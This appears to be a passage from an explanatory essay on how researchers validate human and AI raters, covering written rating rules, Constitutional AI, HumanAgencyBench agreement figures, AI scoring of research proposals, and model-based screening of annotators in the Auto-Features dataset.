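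If 30 of 100 test conversations came from users outside the United States, raters who always chose the US number would score 100% against the rule but miss the intent in up to 30 cases. Adding "in the user's country" to the rule fixes the cases where the country is known. When the country is unknown, a reply that guesses it may satisfy the new rule, while a reply that asks for it does not. A researcher can keep revising the rule, but finds each gap only by reading replies and judging, without relying on the rule, whether they would help the user.

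When raters score against a written rule, the developer no longer has to assume that they can pick up a standard that exists only in the researchers' heads, but it must assume that the rule states its intent. It can test this by having people who know the rule's purpose judge some of the same comparisons without applying its wording. If they often disagree with raters who followed the rule correctly, the rule needs rewriting. Retraining the raters would only make them follow a bad rule more closely.

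### AI models as raters

Anthropic replaced many of its raters with a model in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). For harmful requests, a language model chose between two replies according to a written principle. A reward model then learned from these choices, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Anthropic checked the approach on 438 pairs of replies for which people had set the correct answers in advance. Larger models came closer to matching reward models trained on human choices.

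Mu and colleagues object that some of these principles were too general. An instruction to choose "the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what harm is. Human raters with vague instructions rely on their own experience, while an AI rater relies on patterns learned in training. The AI rater will probably be more consistent, and a developer could mistake that consistency for evidence that the instruction was clear.

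Later projects have given AI raters more detailed criteria and compared them with people. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants help users keep control of their own decisions. One language model wrote the users' messages and another scored the replies, starting at ten points and deducting for listed faults. A reply lost seven points if it gave the full solution to a student who had asked for guidance without the answer. In a preregistered study, 468 people scored some of the same replies.

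The model agreed with the average human score more closely than individual crowdworkers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.583, compared with 0.320 for the crowdworkers. Sturgeon and colleagues inspected the disagreements and tended to agree with the model. These alphas are good evidence that replacing one crowdworker with the model would make the scores less noisy. But 0.583 is still below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff suggests for even tentative conclusions.

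The researchers' own verdict is harder to use because they wrote the criteria that the model applied. They and the model could agree because they shared a standard that the crowdworkers rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people differ about what supports a user's agency. One criterion penalises an assistant for agreeing to be a user's companion, and some people see no harm in that. A reader who had not worked on the criteria would have been a better judge of the disagreements.

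AI raters did much worse on research proposals. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the specialists' label on 60% of the 92 pairs, only narrowly better than chance, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. The standard error for a sample this size is about five points, and it is probably larger here because the same proposals recur in several pairs. Differences between two models are often just noise, but the gap between all the models and the specialists is too large to be noise.

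The models made two kinds of error that would be serious faults in a rater. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

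Fable 5 scored 48% with little computation and 60% with the most, so more reasoning may close some of the gap. The specialists also had advantages over the models, since they could discuss the proposals and Baig and colleagues kept only labels the specialists were sure of. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the 77% and the 60% both measure agreement with the specialists' taste, and a model that correctly predicted which projects would succeed could still score badly.

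A developer that uses an AI rater no longer has to assume that hired people will stay attentive and read every item. It must still trust the human labels used to validate the rater and assume that the validation holds for new material. Mu and colleagues checked their AI rater on replies that a model had written to specification. During training, however, the language model's replies keep changing in whatever way earns reward, and they may become very different from any of the 518 checked examples.

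### AI models as the reference

*Auto-Features*, a dataset paper by Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (November 2026), used a language model in place of a researcher to check people's work. The team worked with Autotrader UK, a car listings site, on a program that finds equipment such as heated seats in adverts. Over 40 university students marked phrases in the adverts, then linked each phrase to the matching entry in the manufacturer's list of features for that car, choosing from about 16 options.

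Ventirozos and colleagues first checked whether a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, could do the linking. Its chance-corrected agreement with the students was 0.682, and the students' agreement with each other was 0.641. The error ranges overlap, and the two figures cover different items, because only 108 tasks had been done by more than one student while the model had redone 1,301. Ventirozos and colleagues therefore claim only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator.

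They then used the model to screen the students. The model redid all 5,440 linking records, and the researchers scored each of 44 annotator accounts against it and, where possible, against other students. They had decided in advance to flag an account only if it did badly on both comparisons. Few students had labelled the same items, so they flagged nobody under this rule. The researchers then departed from the rule and removed the two accounts that clearly disagreed with the model. One scored 0.03 on 6 records and the other scored 0.23 on 24.

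Scores from so few records would not normally justify removing anyone, but removal was justified here because people read every affected record and found that both annotators had misunderstood the task. They had linked phrases to groups of unrelated features, matching "Alarm" with a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The model flagged whose work to review, and people made the final decision. OpenAI and Meta, by contrast, described entry tests in which passing depended mainly on the score.

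Using a model as the reference lets researchers check every annotator, rather than a sample, without labeling every item themselves. But they have to assume that the model and the annotators don't make the same mistakes. That assumption is doubtful here, because earlier Gemini models had marked the phrases the students started from and helped rank the options they saw. If those models left the right feature out of the options, neither the students nor the newer model could choose it. The researchers had also adjusted the newer model's instructions to match students' labels before using it to score the students.

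Ventirozos and colleagues did look for mistakes that the model might make on its own. They had two models from other companies review 1,445 of its links, and these rejected 1.5% and 2.3% of them. Both reviewers rejected 17 of the same links, and in all 17 the chosen feature was not the one in the advert. The reviewers did not look for links that the model had missed.

After the screening, the researchers replaced the two annotators' 30 records with the model's labels, so a small part of the dataset's human-labeled portion now comes from the model. Overall agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693, while the students' agreement with one another did not change. Removing the people who disagree most with a reference nearly always raises agreement with it, whether or not the reference is right.
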